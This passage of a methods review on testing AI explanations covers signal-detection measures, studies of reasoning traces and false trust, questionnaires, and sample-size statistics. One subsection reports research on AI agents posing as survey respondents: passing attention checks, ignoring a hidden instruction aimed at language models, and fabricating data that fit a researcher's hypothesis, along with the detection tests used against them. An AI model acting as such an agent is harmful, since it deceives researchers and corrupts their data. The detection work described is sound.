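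Published values of c should be compared with care, because studies define a hit differently. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies the same formulas to language models that must decide whether to act, and counts a hit when a model acts and should have. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a hit is an error that the person catches. This difference in definition leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c. In small samples, people often accept all or none of the answers, which makes z infinite. The second paper's remedy is to add 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total, so 4 out of 4 becomes 4.5 out of 5.

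With only a single pair of rates, the researcher also has to assume that the evidence for right answers varies as much as the evidence for wrong ones. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) explains that confidence ratings relax this assumption. Each confidence level acts as a separate threshold for accepting an answer and gives one point on a curve, and the area under that curve is the AUC.

Researchers can also test whether people know which of their own judgements to trust. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) describes a second curve for this, which compares how often people are highly confident in correct judgements and in mistaken ones. Someone could be poor at judging an AI's answers but still know which of their judgements were guesses.

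### Reasoning traces and false trust

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether explanations help people judge answers they can't check. The problems came from JEE-Bench, a collection of physics, chemistry and mathematics questions from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The participants, recruited online, lacked expertise in these subjects. Each judged whether an AI's answers to eight problems were correct. Four of the answers were correct. Participants earned $3, plus $0.25 for every correct judgement.

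There were five groups of about 25 people. One saw only the problem and the AI's answer. The others also saw one of the following:

- the AI's reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards an answer
- a summary of that trace
- an explanation of why the answer was correct
- arguments both for and against the answer

A language model wrote the last two with the answer already in its prompt, so they had no connection with how the AI had reached that answer.

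The researchers' main concern is false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. When half of the AI's answers are wrong, false trust equals F/(H + F), where H is the share of correct answers people accept and F is the share of wrong answers they accept. It depends heavily on how often the AI errs. With traces, false trust was 41.9%, but it would have been about 7% if H and F had stayed the same and the AI had been right 90% of the time.

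The published acceptance rates are enough to calculate d′ and c for each group:

| Group | Correct answers accepted (H) | Wrong answers accepted (F) | Accuracy | False trust | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | 47.3% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Explanation in favour | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Summary of trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 43.6% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
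| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 41.9% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Arguments on both sides | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

When half the answers are right, accuracy is (H + 1 − F)/2, so F = H + 1 − 2 × accuracy. The paper lists the answer-only group's accuracy as 53.8% in one place and 53.1% in another. By this formula, only 53.1% fits the acceptance rates. Using 53.8% would make F 52.8% and d′ 0.19, which hardly affects the comparison.

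Palod and colleagues' own figures don't support their conclusion that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and that only two-sided arguments help people distinguish right answers from wrong ones. People who saw traces accepted 14.6 percentage points more of the correct answers than people who saw the answer alone, and almost exactly the same share of the wrong ones. Traces improved people's ability to tell the two apart (d′) about as much as two-sided arguments did. The two groups differed in their criterion, or how readily they accepted an answer. Compared with seeing the answer alone, seeing traces made people readier to accept it, while seeing both sides made little difference.

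People accepted more correct answers and rejected more wrong ones with two-sided arguments, summaries or traces than with the answer alone, although the margin for traces was a fifth of a point. The paper also describes two-sided arguments as the only condition in which people did both, which these results contradict.

The significance tests don't support the stronger conclusion. In a regression that allowed for differences between people and between problems, judgements were significantly more accurate with two-sided arguments than with the answer alone (p = .032). But Palod and colleagues compared every other group with the two-sided group, so they did not test traces against the answer alone. Accuracy was almost the same with traces as with two-sided arguments (odds ratio 1.01, p = .933), so if the regression shows an improvement over the answer alone for one, it should show about the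 same improvement for the other. People who saw one-sided explanations were significantly more likely to accept wrong answers than people who saw both sides (p = .017). The difference between people who saw traces and those who saw both sides was not significant (p = .139).

Even the benefit of two-sided arguments is uncertain. The two significant results come from 12 comparisons of accuracy and acceptance, apparently without correction for multiple comparisons. In a simpler analysis in the same paper, accuracy was 7.3 points higher with two-sided arguments than with the answer alone, with a 95% interval from −2.6 to 17.0. The regression's interval is also suspiciously narrow. It puts the odds of a correct judgement with the answer alone at 0.53 to 0.97 times the odds with two-sided arguments. The raw counts give a range of about 0.50 to 1.11 even when every judgement is treated as independent,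 and allowing for differences between people would normally widen it. Even assuming independence, each difference in d′ has a margin of about 0.5 either way, so the gain from traces isn't established either.

As with advice in decision tasks, whether readily accepting an AI's answers does harm depends on how often the AI is wrong. If people kept the same acceptance rates with an AI that was right 90% of the time, their judgements would be 72% accurate with traces and 66% with two-sided arguments. With an AI that was right 25% of the time, the figures would be 53% and 57%. The harm also depends on how serious it is to accept a wrong answer or reject a right one. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* therefore defines over-reliance as a criterion for acceptance that is too lenient for the stakes. By that definition, acceptance rates alone can't show that traces caused over-reliance.

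Before seeing the AI's answer, participants said whether they could solve each problem. The experiment was meant to study the problems they said they could not solve. On those, they were 58.9% accurate with traces, 56.7% with two-sided arguments and 46.7% with the answer alone. Two-sided arguments had their clearest advantage on problems participants thought they might solve with more time, where accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.7% for traces and 47.4% for the answer alone.

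People overreacted to whether a trace seemed helpful. They accepted 86.7% of answers when they said the trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, and 35.6% when they said it hadn't. The published figures imply that about 45% of the answers were wrong in the helpful cases and 56% in the unhelpful ones, so an unhelpful trace was a sign of error, but a much weaker one than people took it for. Some people may also have called a trace helpful because they had already accepted the answer. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that agreement with a model's output was the strongest influence on people's trust in it, even when the displayed reasoning was flawed.

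Two features of the design limit what can be concluded from the experiment about two-sided arguments. Four of the eight problems were the same for everyone, so half of all judgements concern those four. The arguments against an answer also served as a warning that it might be wrong. Researchers could test whether the arguments themselves made any difference by adding a group that sees a one-sided explanation with a plain warning.

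### A language model's confidence and people's confidence in it

A language model assigns probabilities to its possible answers, but users normally see only the text it writes. Steyvers and colleagues measured how much of the information in those probabilities fails to reach users. In their first experiment, 122 people read a model's answers with its ordinary explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 had answered multiple-choice questions, and a small version of GPT-4o had answered trivia questions. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used the probability the model gave to its chosen option as its confidence. For trivia, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true".

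In a statement from UC Irvine (2025), Steyvers uses "calibration gap" for the difference in calibration and "discrimination gap" for the difference in the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE: model | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| ECE: people, ordinary explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| ECE: people, wording matched to model's confidence | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
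| AUC: model | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| AUC: people, ordinary explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| AUC: people, wording matched to model's confidence | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

The discrimination gap was large for all three models. Their internal probabilities separated right from wrong answers fairly well, while people reading the explanations did only a little better than chance. People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a topic were not significantly better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

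The calibration gap is less consistent. Steyvers and colleagues describe the models' error as much lower than people's throughout, but for GPT-4o the difference is only 0.024. The choice of questions also made people look more overconfident than they might be in ordinary use. To cover all levels of model confidence, the researchers included an unusually large share of questions on which the models were unsure. GPT-4o was right on 85% of a broad sample of 5,000 trivia questions but on only 63% of those in the experiment. Someone who expected 85% accuracy would have been correct about the broad sample but overconfident by 22 percentage points in the experiment. The choice of questions is a weaker explanation for the discrimination gap, because AUC does not depend directly on how many answers are right.

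The second experiment, with 179 other people, varied both the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. Extra length made people more confident (in signal detection terms, it shifted their criterion) but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare phrase such as "I am not sure". The Bayes factor of 0.23 is moderate evidence that length made no difference to discrimination.

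Because people responded to expressions of doubt, one possible remedy is for the model to sound unsure when its internal confidence is low. The matched rows of the table estimate the effect. To produce them, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the responses from the second experiment in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence, so no participant received a full set of matched explanations. They also chose the cut-offs between low, medium and high confidence that gave the best results on those same responses, which makes the remedy look somewhat better than it is. For GPT-3.5, the average over all the cut-offs they tried was still better than with ordinary explanations (AUC 0.649 and ECE 0.203).

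The improvement came from passing on the model's own estimate, and showing users a probability without any explanation might have worked as well. Participants also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, and matched wording did not make their answers more accurate. Most knew too little about the subjects to replace an answer they doubted with a better one. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

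## What questionnaires can show

Many experiments end with a questionnaire about the explanations. Questionnaires are cheap, suit almost any system, and can be scored without working out the right answers first. But high ratings don't reliably show that people understood the system, so researchers still need most of the harder tests.

### The usual scales

*Measures for explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) describes a common questionnaire, the explanation satisfaction scale. The paper defines satisfaction as the degree to which users feel they sufficiently understand the system. After working with the system, users rate from 1 to 5 how much they agree with each statement in a list. Researchers who didn't build the system can use a very similar list, the explanation goodness checklist, to judge its explanations before users see them.

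Other questionnaires cover trust, perceived understanding and mental effort. The first two items below use the wording of *Features of Explainability* (2022), a study of explanations in an app. The last item comes from the NASA Task Load Index, a workload questionnaire.

| Scale | What it measures | Sample item |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation satisfaction | Whether users feel the explanation is good enough | "The explanation of how the app works has sufficient detail." |
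| Trust | Whether users believe they can depend on the system | "I can count on it to be correct all the time." |
| Perceived understanding | How well users think they understand the system | "I understand how the application's algorithm works." |
| Mental effort | How hard the task felt | "How mentally demanding was the task?" |

Some questionnaire items concern abilities that an experimenter could test. For example, one satisfaction item is about whether the explanation helps the user judge when to trust the app. Users who agree with it may be wrong about their ability to make that judgment. Hoffman and colleagues warn that people may feel satisfied even when their understanding is patchy or flawed.

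Another problem with trust scores is that a higher score isn't always better. If an app is right 70% of the time, a well-informed user should disagree with the statement that it is "correct all the time". A good explanation of a flawed system should therefore lower its trust score.

Researchers often check a scale by calculating Cronbach's alpha:

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − Σ sᵢ² / s²)

Here k is the number of items, sᵢ² is the variance of people's answers to item i, and s² is the variance of their total scores. Alpha is close to 1 when people who score high on one item also tend to score high on the others. In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025), alpha was 0.73 for the trust items of a widely used questionnaire and 0.68 for the distrust items. A high alpha shows that answers to the items are correlated, but not what the items measure. Ten versions of "I understand the system"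 would have a high alpha even if everyone who agreed with them was mistaken.

### Trust and reliance

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, which reviews 22 experiments, describes trust as the attitude that a system will help its users when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is observable behaviour, such as accepting or rejecting advice. A nurse may distrust a scheduling program but have to follow it. Someone else may trust a program because it usually agrees with them, and such a program seldom changes their decisions.

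Even together, trust ratings and reliance rates don't show whether people rely on a system appropriately. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations, 70 of which are right. Two people both rate their trust in it as 4 out of 5, and both accept 70 recommendations. One accepts all the right ones, while the other accepts 49 right ones and 21 wrong ones. Researchers can tell the two apart only by comparing each decision with the correct answer.

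Of the 22 experiments in the review, 20 collected both ratings and measures of behaviour. The reviewers conclude that ratings of trust and confidence don't necessarily show whether people rely on a system appropriately. They base this mainly on definitions and examples, and don't pool the studies to estimate how closely ratings and behaviour agree.

### Do higher ratings go with better performance?

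Ratings could predict performance in two ways. People who rate an explanation highly might perform better than people who don't, or the explanation with the highest average rating might produce the best performance. Someone using ratings to choose between explanation methods needs the second to be true.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2022) reports an early large comparison of explanations. The researchers, at Georgia Tech, had 286 people answer 14 common-sense questions about imaginary characters. A virtual agent suggested an answer to each question and was wrong five times. Each participant saw one of seven kinds of explanation, or none, and then completed a trust questionnaire and a 30-item survey about how explainable the agent was.

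People who rated the agent as more explainable also trusted it more (ρ = 0.56), but they were only slightly more accurate (ρ = 0.15). Squaring these rank correlations shows that explainability ratings share about 31% of their variation with trust and about 2% with accuracy.

Survey scores also differed more clearly between the kinds of explanation than performance did. Out of a possible 210 points, counterfactual explanations averaged 177, no explanation 158 and a table of probabilities 145. Neither accuracy nor how often participants followed advice differed significantly between the groups.

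The small correlation with accuracy doesn't establish Silva and colleagues' claim that explainability significantly improves performance. Participants saw the right answer and their running score after every question, so those who had done well may have rated the explanations more generously at the end. Some survey items were about simulatability, such as being able to "repeat the steps that the agent took to reach its conclusion", but the researchers never asked participants to do this.

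The strong correlation between explainability and trust may exist partly because some people rate everything favourably. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) found that people's general inclination to trust technology affected all their ratings of understanding and trust.

### A conversational assistant

He and colleagues tested whether people understand an AI better when they can discuss its advice with an assistant. Their 306 participants judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. One group saw only the advice, and another could also open a dashboard with five kinds of explanation. Two groups got the same kinds of explanation from a menu-driven chat assistant. In one of these two groups, the assistant also steered participants back to the features they had based their first decision on. The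 last group could type questions to an assistant running on GPT-4.

RAIR is how often people switch from a wrong answer to correct advice, and RSR is how often they keep a right answer when the advice is wrong.

| Group | Agreement with advice | RAIR | RSR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 74% | 35% | 57% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 86% | 50% | 29% | 65% |
| Menu-driven chat | 89% | 60% | 23% | 67% |
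| Menu-driven chat with steering | 85% | 52% | 26% | 64% |
| GPT-4 chat | 89% | 48% | 11% | 63% |

All four groups given explanations had significantly lower RSR than the group given advice alone, and the GPT-4 assistant group had significantly lower RSR than the dashboard group. Accuracy did not differ significantly between groups. These figures are rough because each person saw only three wrong recommendations. The researchers also had not preregistered the GPT-4 group, which was a follow-up.

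According to the abstract, chat gave people a better understanding of the AI and more trust in it than the dashboard did, but the tests don't support this. Perceived understanding did not differ significantly between the dashboard and the two menu-driven chats. One measure of trust was how understandable and predictable people found the AI. People with any of the three interfaces rated it higher on this measure than people with advice alone, but ratings for the chats were not significantly higher than for the dashboard. The other two measures of trust showed no significant effect.

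The ratings also failed to reveal that the group with the GPT-4 assistant overrelied on the AI the most. The four groups that received explanations rated them about equally complete, coherent, clear and useful. The GPT-4 group tended to trust the AI slightly less than the other three, but the difference was not significant. In an exploratory analysis, people who gave higher ratings for understanding, usefulness and trust also tended to overrely more.

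He and colleagues tried to measure understanding objectively. They asked participants which three features had most influenced their own decision, then compared their answers with SHAP's ranking of the features that had influenced the AI. The GPT-4 group scored worst, but someone who understood the AI's reasons and disagreed with them would also get a low score.

The researchers suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, the tendency to overestimate how well one understands something complicated, but they did not test for it directly. A direct test could ask people to rate their understanding, explain how the system works, and then rate their understanding again. Hoffman and colleagues note that putting one's understanding into words can correct this overestimate.

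### Six ways to show a model's reasoning

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared people's preferences with their ability to find mistakes. GPT-5 answered arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats:

- a direct answer
- plain step-by-step reasoning
- several step-by-step attempts and a majority vote
- a plan, then its execution
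- a series of smaller problems
- a general template applied to the problem

The researchers kept 27 problems that GPT-5 had solved correctly in every format. Each of the 50 participants, recruited from university classes, worked on three problems and saw all six formats for each.

For the first problem, participants identified the important steps, but they agreed only modestly on which steps mattered. For the second, they looked for mistakes in reasoning that was either correct or contained one planted error. For the third, they rated how much they would rely on the reasoning and how easy it was to understand. At the end, they chose the format they had found most helpful overall, and five had no preference.

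| Format | Votes | False alarms on correct reasoning | Planted errors located | Would rely on it (1–5) | Ease (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 3 | 3 of 24 | 15 of 26 | 3.32 | 3.66 |
| Plain steps | 11 | 2 of 26 | 21 of 24 | 4.04 | 4.12 |
| Several attempts | 0 | 13 of 104 | 30 of 46 | 3.37 | 3.61 |
| Plan first | 13 | 5 of 26 | 12 of 24 | 3.88 | 3.62 |
| Smaller problems | 11 | 5 of 24 | 19 of 26 | 3.52 | 3.28 |
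| Template | 7 | 4 of 23 | 12 of 27 | 3.54 | 3.08 |

Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer plans and smaller problems, while plain steps are better for checking. The evidence for the second claim is stronger. Participants located 88% of planted errors with plain steps and 50% with plans. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives p ≈ .01 for this difference before correcting for the number of formats compared. The advantage of plain steps over smaller problems could easily be chance. So could the difference between 2 false alarms in 26 and 5 in 24 (p ≈ .24), especially because the researchers counted "I cannot determine" as a false alarm. The mix of errors also differed between formats, because only two of them had errors planted in the factual problems.

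The evidence about preference is weak, since plans beat plain steps by two votes and smaller problems tied with plain steps. Other ratings matched performance well. Plain steps scored highest for reliance and ease, and more participants (16 of 50) chose them than any other format as the one that made errors easiest to detect. But when asked which format made them most confident in deciding whether to trust the reasoning, 16 participants chose plans and 4 chose plain steps. Whether the questionnaire identified the best format for checking therefore depended on the question.

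Lim and colleagues also warn that some preferred formats combine high trust with little willingness to verify. However, average answers for every format were closer to "I would probably verify it" than to "I would probably not verify it". Participants rated reasoning that contained no planted errors, so being willing to rely on it was not a mistake. The ratings also record what people said they would do, which is an attitude rather than reliance.

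### What ratings are good for

Questionnaires can measure how much effort an explanation takes to use, which a test score doesn't show. In *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026) had 64 students spend half an hour working out how an unfamiliar classifier behaved. All the students could generate as many counterfactual examples as they liked. The settings that controlled which features changed were fixed for one group, varied automatically for another, and adjusted with sliders by the third.

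Students with the sliders were significantly more frustrated than either of the other groups, and found the task more mentally demanding than students with fixed settings did. They did not do significantly better on a test of how the classifier worked, and all three groups averaged between 7.4 and 7.7 out of 10. With about 21 students per group, the study could have missed a modest benefit.

The same experiment shows why one rating can't replace another. Students rated their understanding highest with fixed settings (4.3 out of 7) and lowest with sliders (3.0), a significant difference. Satisfaction did not differ significantly, and its averages ran in the opposite direction. A researcher who asked only about satisfaction would have missed students' doubts about their understanding.

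Ratings can also help predict whether people will use an explanation. An accurate explanation is of little use if people ignore it, and complaints can show designers what to fix. None of Lim and colleagues' participants chose the format with several attempts as the most helpful, which is a good reason to find out what put them off. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), an earlier version of Hoffman and colleagues' paper, goes too far in suggesting that willingness to adopt a system may be the most direct test of how well it works in practice. The paper also acknowledges that many users may be satisfied with shallow explanations.

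Gyevnar and Towers object to using opinions as evidence that an explanation works, but they regard subjective and objective measures as complementary. Users' performance shows whether an explanation helped, and their ratings and comments can suggest why it did or didn't.

Users' ratings sometimes agree with tests of their understanding, as in Cohen and colleagues' LSAT experiment, but they didn't in the Ms. Pacman and Social Security studies. Ratings are therefore unreliable evidence of understanding, and a researcher who collects only ratings can't tell when to believe them.

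## Participants, sample size and statistical analysis

The people who test an explanation should resemble the people who will use it. An explanation of a refused loan has to make sense to applicants, and a list of a model's typical errors has to help developers fix them. But researchers mostly recruit people who are easy to find. Of the 220 user studies that Peters and Carman (2023) reviewed in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, 152 involved only lay people and 14 involved only experts in the relevant field.

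### Who should take part

Crowd workers, who do short paid tasks through online platforms, are suitable for testing explanations meant for the public. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) recruited 320 of them for a task about credit limits. Most reported less than moderate familiarity with AI (71%) and with applying for a credit limit (81%). Testing such participants can show whether newcomers understand an explanation, but not whether loan officers would.

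Computing students and developers read charts and weights more easily than most users, so their success is weak evidence that the public would also succeed. They are the right participants if the explanation is meant for debugging. Domain experts can check a system's advice against what they already know, which changes what an explanation can add. Rong and colleagues cite one experiment in which explanations improved novices' performance and worsened experts'. In another, experts gained most from examples and novices from highlighted features.

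Some findings from lay participants probably carry over to experts better than others. If lay people forget a long rule once it leaves the screen, experts may well forget it too. But how often people catch a system's mistakes depends on what they know. In the lay experiment of *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), participants checked for defects with an AI's help. They overruled 79.1% of its wrong predictions when they saw explanations, compared with 65.8% when they didn't. Although this is good evidence about defects a lay person can see, it is weak evidence about how explanations would affect a diagnosis that takes years to learn.

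Experts are scarce, which limits how many groups a study can compare. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) had enough lay people for eight groups but only enough skin-disease experts for two. The lay people played Blackjack and the experts diagnosed skin disease, so a difference between the two studies could come from either the task or expertise. Giving lay people and experts the same task would separate the effect of expertise from that of the task.

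Experts who agree to take part in a study may also be unrepresentative of their profession. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) recruited eight professionals who score sleep recordings. Many others declined, mainly because they feared losing their jobs to AI or giving away their expertise. Those who took part may have been more favorable to AI than their colleagues.

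### Training, checks and pay

Participants need enough training to read the explanation, but no more than real users would get. A comprehension check tests whether they understood the instructions. An attention check identifies people who aren't reading, for example by telling them to select "disagree".

Both kinds of check can bias the result if they remove different people from different groups. Suppose an explanation is useless and is tested with two groups of 100 people. Half of each group scores 80% and half scores 50%, so both groups average 65%. If a check that people read the explanation removes 30 of the lower scorers from the explanation group alone, that group's average rises to 71.4%, and the explanation appears to add more than 6 points. Researchers can avoid this by giving everyone the same check before assigning them to groups.

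Pay gives participants a reason to try. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies of AI-assisted decisions by crowd workers and found that 52 mentioned a bonus. One study paid $5 to anyone who scored above 65%, which gives little incentive to people who are sure to pass or sure to fail. A small payment for each correct answer maintains the incentive throughout the task. If participants state probabilities, the bonus can depend on their Brier score.

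The researcher also has to decide which behaviour to reward. A prediction test should pay participants for matching the system's output, and a decision task should pay them for making the right decision. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) notes that the usual accuracy bonus pays the same whether people work out the answer or copy the AI. The paper tests bonuses that reward independent effort more where human judgement adds most. These bonuses may improve decisions, but if real users have no similar incentive, the results will misrepresent how they rely on the system.

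### When the participant is a language model

Online experiments may also now collect answers from AI instead of people. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an agent that completes surveys by itself. It keeps to an invented personal profile, remembers its earlier answers, and simulates typing mistakes. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. When a question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first digits of pi, it typed 17 every time. It could also infer a researcher's hypothesis and produce data that supported it.

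Westwood showed that this is possible but did not measure how often it happens. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) estimated that in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They tried 12 detection tests on 211 people in person and on several AI agents, then kept the five that caught agents while rarely flagging humans. Only 2.4% of the in-person group failed any of the five. Online, the share ranged from 6% on Prolific, which was not significantly different from the in-person group, to 41% on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk).

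Other estimates differ, partly because they count different things. In data from summer 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, suspected 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on MTurk of using a chatbot to write at least one answer. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports a study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and 16% of those from MTurk. Prolific funded that study and built its detector, which outside researchers cannot inspect. All three estimates are far higher for MTurk than for Prolific or the other companies. MTurk stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

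Researchers have been slow to change their defences against AI-assisted responses. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), a survey of researchers who collect free text from crowd workers, attention checks were still among the most common measures (61.3%), behind warnings against using AI (67.7%). Software that looks only at the text isn't enough either. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) found that detectors' performance fell towards chance when an agent imitated a whole respondent.

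The more effective tests exploit differences in how people and AI systems complete a survey. The five that Zhang and colleagues kept were:

- typing that is too fast or too regular, or pasting that doesn't look human
- a question that most people can't answer but a language model can
- two hidden instructions, in transparent text that only software reads
- reCAPTCHA, a commercial service that scores how human a visitor's behaviour looks

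One agent, whose designer knew all the tests, evaded detection on the four it attempted, though it cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise researchers to keep changing their tests so that nobody can prepare for them.

Preventing participants from pasting text is less promising. When Xu and Malkin tried it on MTurk, 29.4% of responses were irrelevant or as short as "yes", and at least 27.5% of participants still seemed to have used a chatbot. Comprehension checks caught some of the suspected chatbot users in their other surveys, where 67.4% of them passed, compared with 90.9% of everyone else. The suspected users may have used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the rest.

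Many tests of explanations only ask participants to click buttons, so researchers have no typing to analyse for signs that a chatbot is answering. They could get some by asking participants to write a sentence about why they made a prediction. Otherwise, a chatbot that reads the explanation well could make it seem to have helped people when it had not.

### How many people an experiment needs

Statistical power is the chance that an experiment will detect an effect of a given size if it exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%, and call a result significant if p is below .05. To compare two proportions, p₁ and p₂, the number of independent answers needed in each condition is approximately

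n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. If an explanation raises accuracy from 60% to 70%, n = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.21) / 0.01, or about 353.

With 20 questions each, 18 people would supply 353 answers. But answers from one person are not independent, because some people are better at the task than others. The design effect corrects for this:

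design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of questions per person and ρ is the correlation between answers from the same person. If ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, and the experiment needs about 1,020 answers, or 52 people, in each condition. With 18 people, its power would be about 38%.

Asking more questions helps less and less:

| Questions per person | Design effect | People per condition |
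|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 353 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 68 |
| 20 | 2.9 | 52 |
| 40 | 4.9 | 44 |
| 100 | 10.9 | 39 |

The required sample size depends heavily on the assumptions. With 20 questions per person, a study needs 85 people per condition if ρ is 0.2. It needs 213, even with ρ at 0.1, if the explanation raises accuracy by only 5 points, to 65%. A study with groups of 20 answering ten questions each, as in Cohen and colleagues' LSAT experiment, can reliably detect only differences of about 19 points or more. A pilot study can give a rough value for ρ, but a small pilot is a poor guide to the size of the effect, so it is safer to plan for the smallest improvement that would matter to users.

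Careless participants and bots also increase the required sample size. If a tenth of all participants score the same with or without the explanation, a 10-point gain shrinks to 9 points, and the experiment needs about 23% more people to detect it.

*Explanation Navigator* is better planned than most studies, but its sample-size calculation relies on a common shortcut. The researchers assumed a conventional "medium" effect, which gave the standard figure of 53 people per condition for comparing the average scores of three groups. An effect of that size is a gap of roughly 0.6 standard deviations between the best and worst groups if the third lies midway. They then analysed individual answers with a different kind of model. The calculation does not show how large a difference in accuracy, in percentage points, the study could detect.

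### Variation between people and between test cases

That different kind of model is a mixed-effects logistic regression, which suits data where many people answer many questions:

log[Pᵢⱼ / (1 − Pᵢⱼ)] = β₀ + β₁xᵢ + uᵢ + wⱼ

Pᵢⱼ is the probability that person i answers test case j correctly, and xᵢ is 1 if that person saw explanations and 0 otherwise. The person's ability is uᵢ, and wⱼ is how easy the case is. The model treats both as random draws from bell curves centred on zero and estimates the width of each curve. β₁ is the effect of the explanation. For an average person on an average case, a rise from 60% to 70% correct gives a β₁ of 0.44.

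Leaving out uᵢ treats 20 answers from one person as if 20 people had given them. In the example above, the standard error is too small by a factor of √2.9, or about 1.7. An explanation with no effect would produce a "significant" result about 25% of the time instead of 5%.

Leaving out wⱼ treats the chosen test cases as the only ones of interest. If the two groups see different cases, one group may get easier ones, and the resulting difference in accuracy will look like an effect of the explanation. Giving both groups the same cases removes that problem, but the explanation may still help on some cases more than others, so the model should also include a term, vⱼxᵢ, that lets the benefit vary between cases.

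If the benefit has a standard deviation of 15 points across cases, an average over 20 cases has a standard error of at least 15/√20, or 3.4 points, however many people take part. A measured gain of 10 points would then have a margin of error of about 7 points either way. Using 80 cases and showing each person a random 20 of them would halve that margin. The figure of 52 people does not account for variation between cases, so it is a minimum. Experiments on trained agents have another source of error, because agents trained in the same way can behave differently.

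### Many comparisons and flexible plans

If no explanation works, 20 independent tests at the .05 level have a 64% chance of producing at least one significant result. Hase and Bansal's 20 comparisons overlapped, so the exact figure doesn't apply to them, but making that many comparisons still raised the risk of a false positive.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so with a threshold of .05, each of 20 tests needs p below .0025. The Šidák correction, which Xu and Malkin used, gives almost the same threshold (.00256). Holm's method is never stricter than Bonferroni's and often less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with .05/20, the next with .05/19, and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

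Correcting for 20 comparisons lowers the significance threshold to .0025, which raises the required sample from 52 to 98 people per condition. Researchers can avoid this increase by naming one main comparison in advance, and they can still report the others as exploratory.

To preregister a study, researchers post a public, dated plan before collecting data, with their hypotheses, measures, sample size and rules for excluding people. For a test of an explanation, the plan should also give the statistical model and say when data collection will stop. A researcher who checks the results five times during data collection, and stops as soon as p falls below .05, has about a 14% chance of a false positive. Preregistration doesn't fix a poorly designed test, and researchers may have good reasons to depart from their plan, but readers can see where they did.

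Exclusion rules need the same care, because a researcher who can see the results can usually find a reason to drop participants whose data are unwelcome. The rules should not depend on how well participants did on the test itself. *Explanation Navigator* excluded only four of its 320 participants, all for failing two attention checks. A study that excludes many more should report the number excluded from each condition and repeat the analysis with everyone included.

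### What a non-significant result means

Suppose 52 people per condition answer 20 questions each, and accuracy is 62% with the explanation and 60% without. With ρ at 0.1, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −5 to +9 points. The result is not significant, but the explanation could still lower accuracy slightly or raise it by nearly as much as the researchers hoped.

Peters and Carman make this mistake themselves. They tested whether studies with broad conclusions had larger samples than studies with cautious ones, and found no significant relationship (p = .061). They took this to suggest that many of the broad conclusions lacked support. But the interval for the correlation ran from −.01 to .34, which includes a moderate relationship. When they removed papers that had not been peer reviewed, the relationship became significant (p = .027).

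To show that an explanation makes no useful difference, researchers have to specify the smallest difference that would be useful, such as 5 points. An equivalence test uses this difference as its margin and consists of two one-sided tests, one to rule out a gain of 5 points or more and one to rule out a loss of 5 points or more. Both are significant at the .05 level exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −5 and +5. In the example, that interval runs from −4 to +8, so the test is inconclusive.

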